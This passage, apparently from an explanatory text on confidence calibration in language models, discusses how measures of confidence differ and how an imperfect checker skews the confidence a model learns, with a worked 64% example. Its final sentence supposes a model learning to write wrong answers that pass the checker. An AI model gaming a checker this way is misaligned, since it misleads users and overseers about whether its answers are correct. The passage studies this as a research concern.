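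The result also depends on which kind of confidence is measured, as the two measures used by Ma and colleagues showed. None of these studies measured how assured an answer sounds, which is what users notice when it contains no number. Training a model to add an accurate percentage might not change the answer's tone.

A checker can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in marking may affect the confidence a model learns. If a model is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones, 64% of the model's answers earn the reward. A proper scoring rule would then train the model to state 64%, the chance that the checker will accept the answer. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy would be larger with a weak checker, such as the two simple tests that Wen and colleagues used to reward programs, and it would grow if the model learned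 to write wrong answers that pass.
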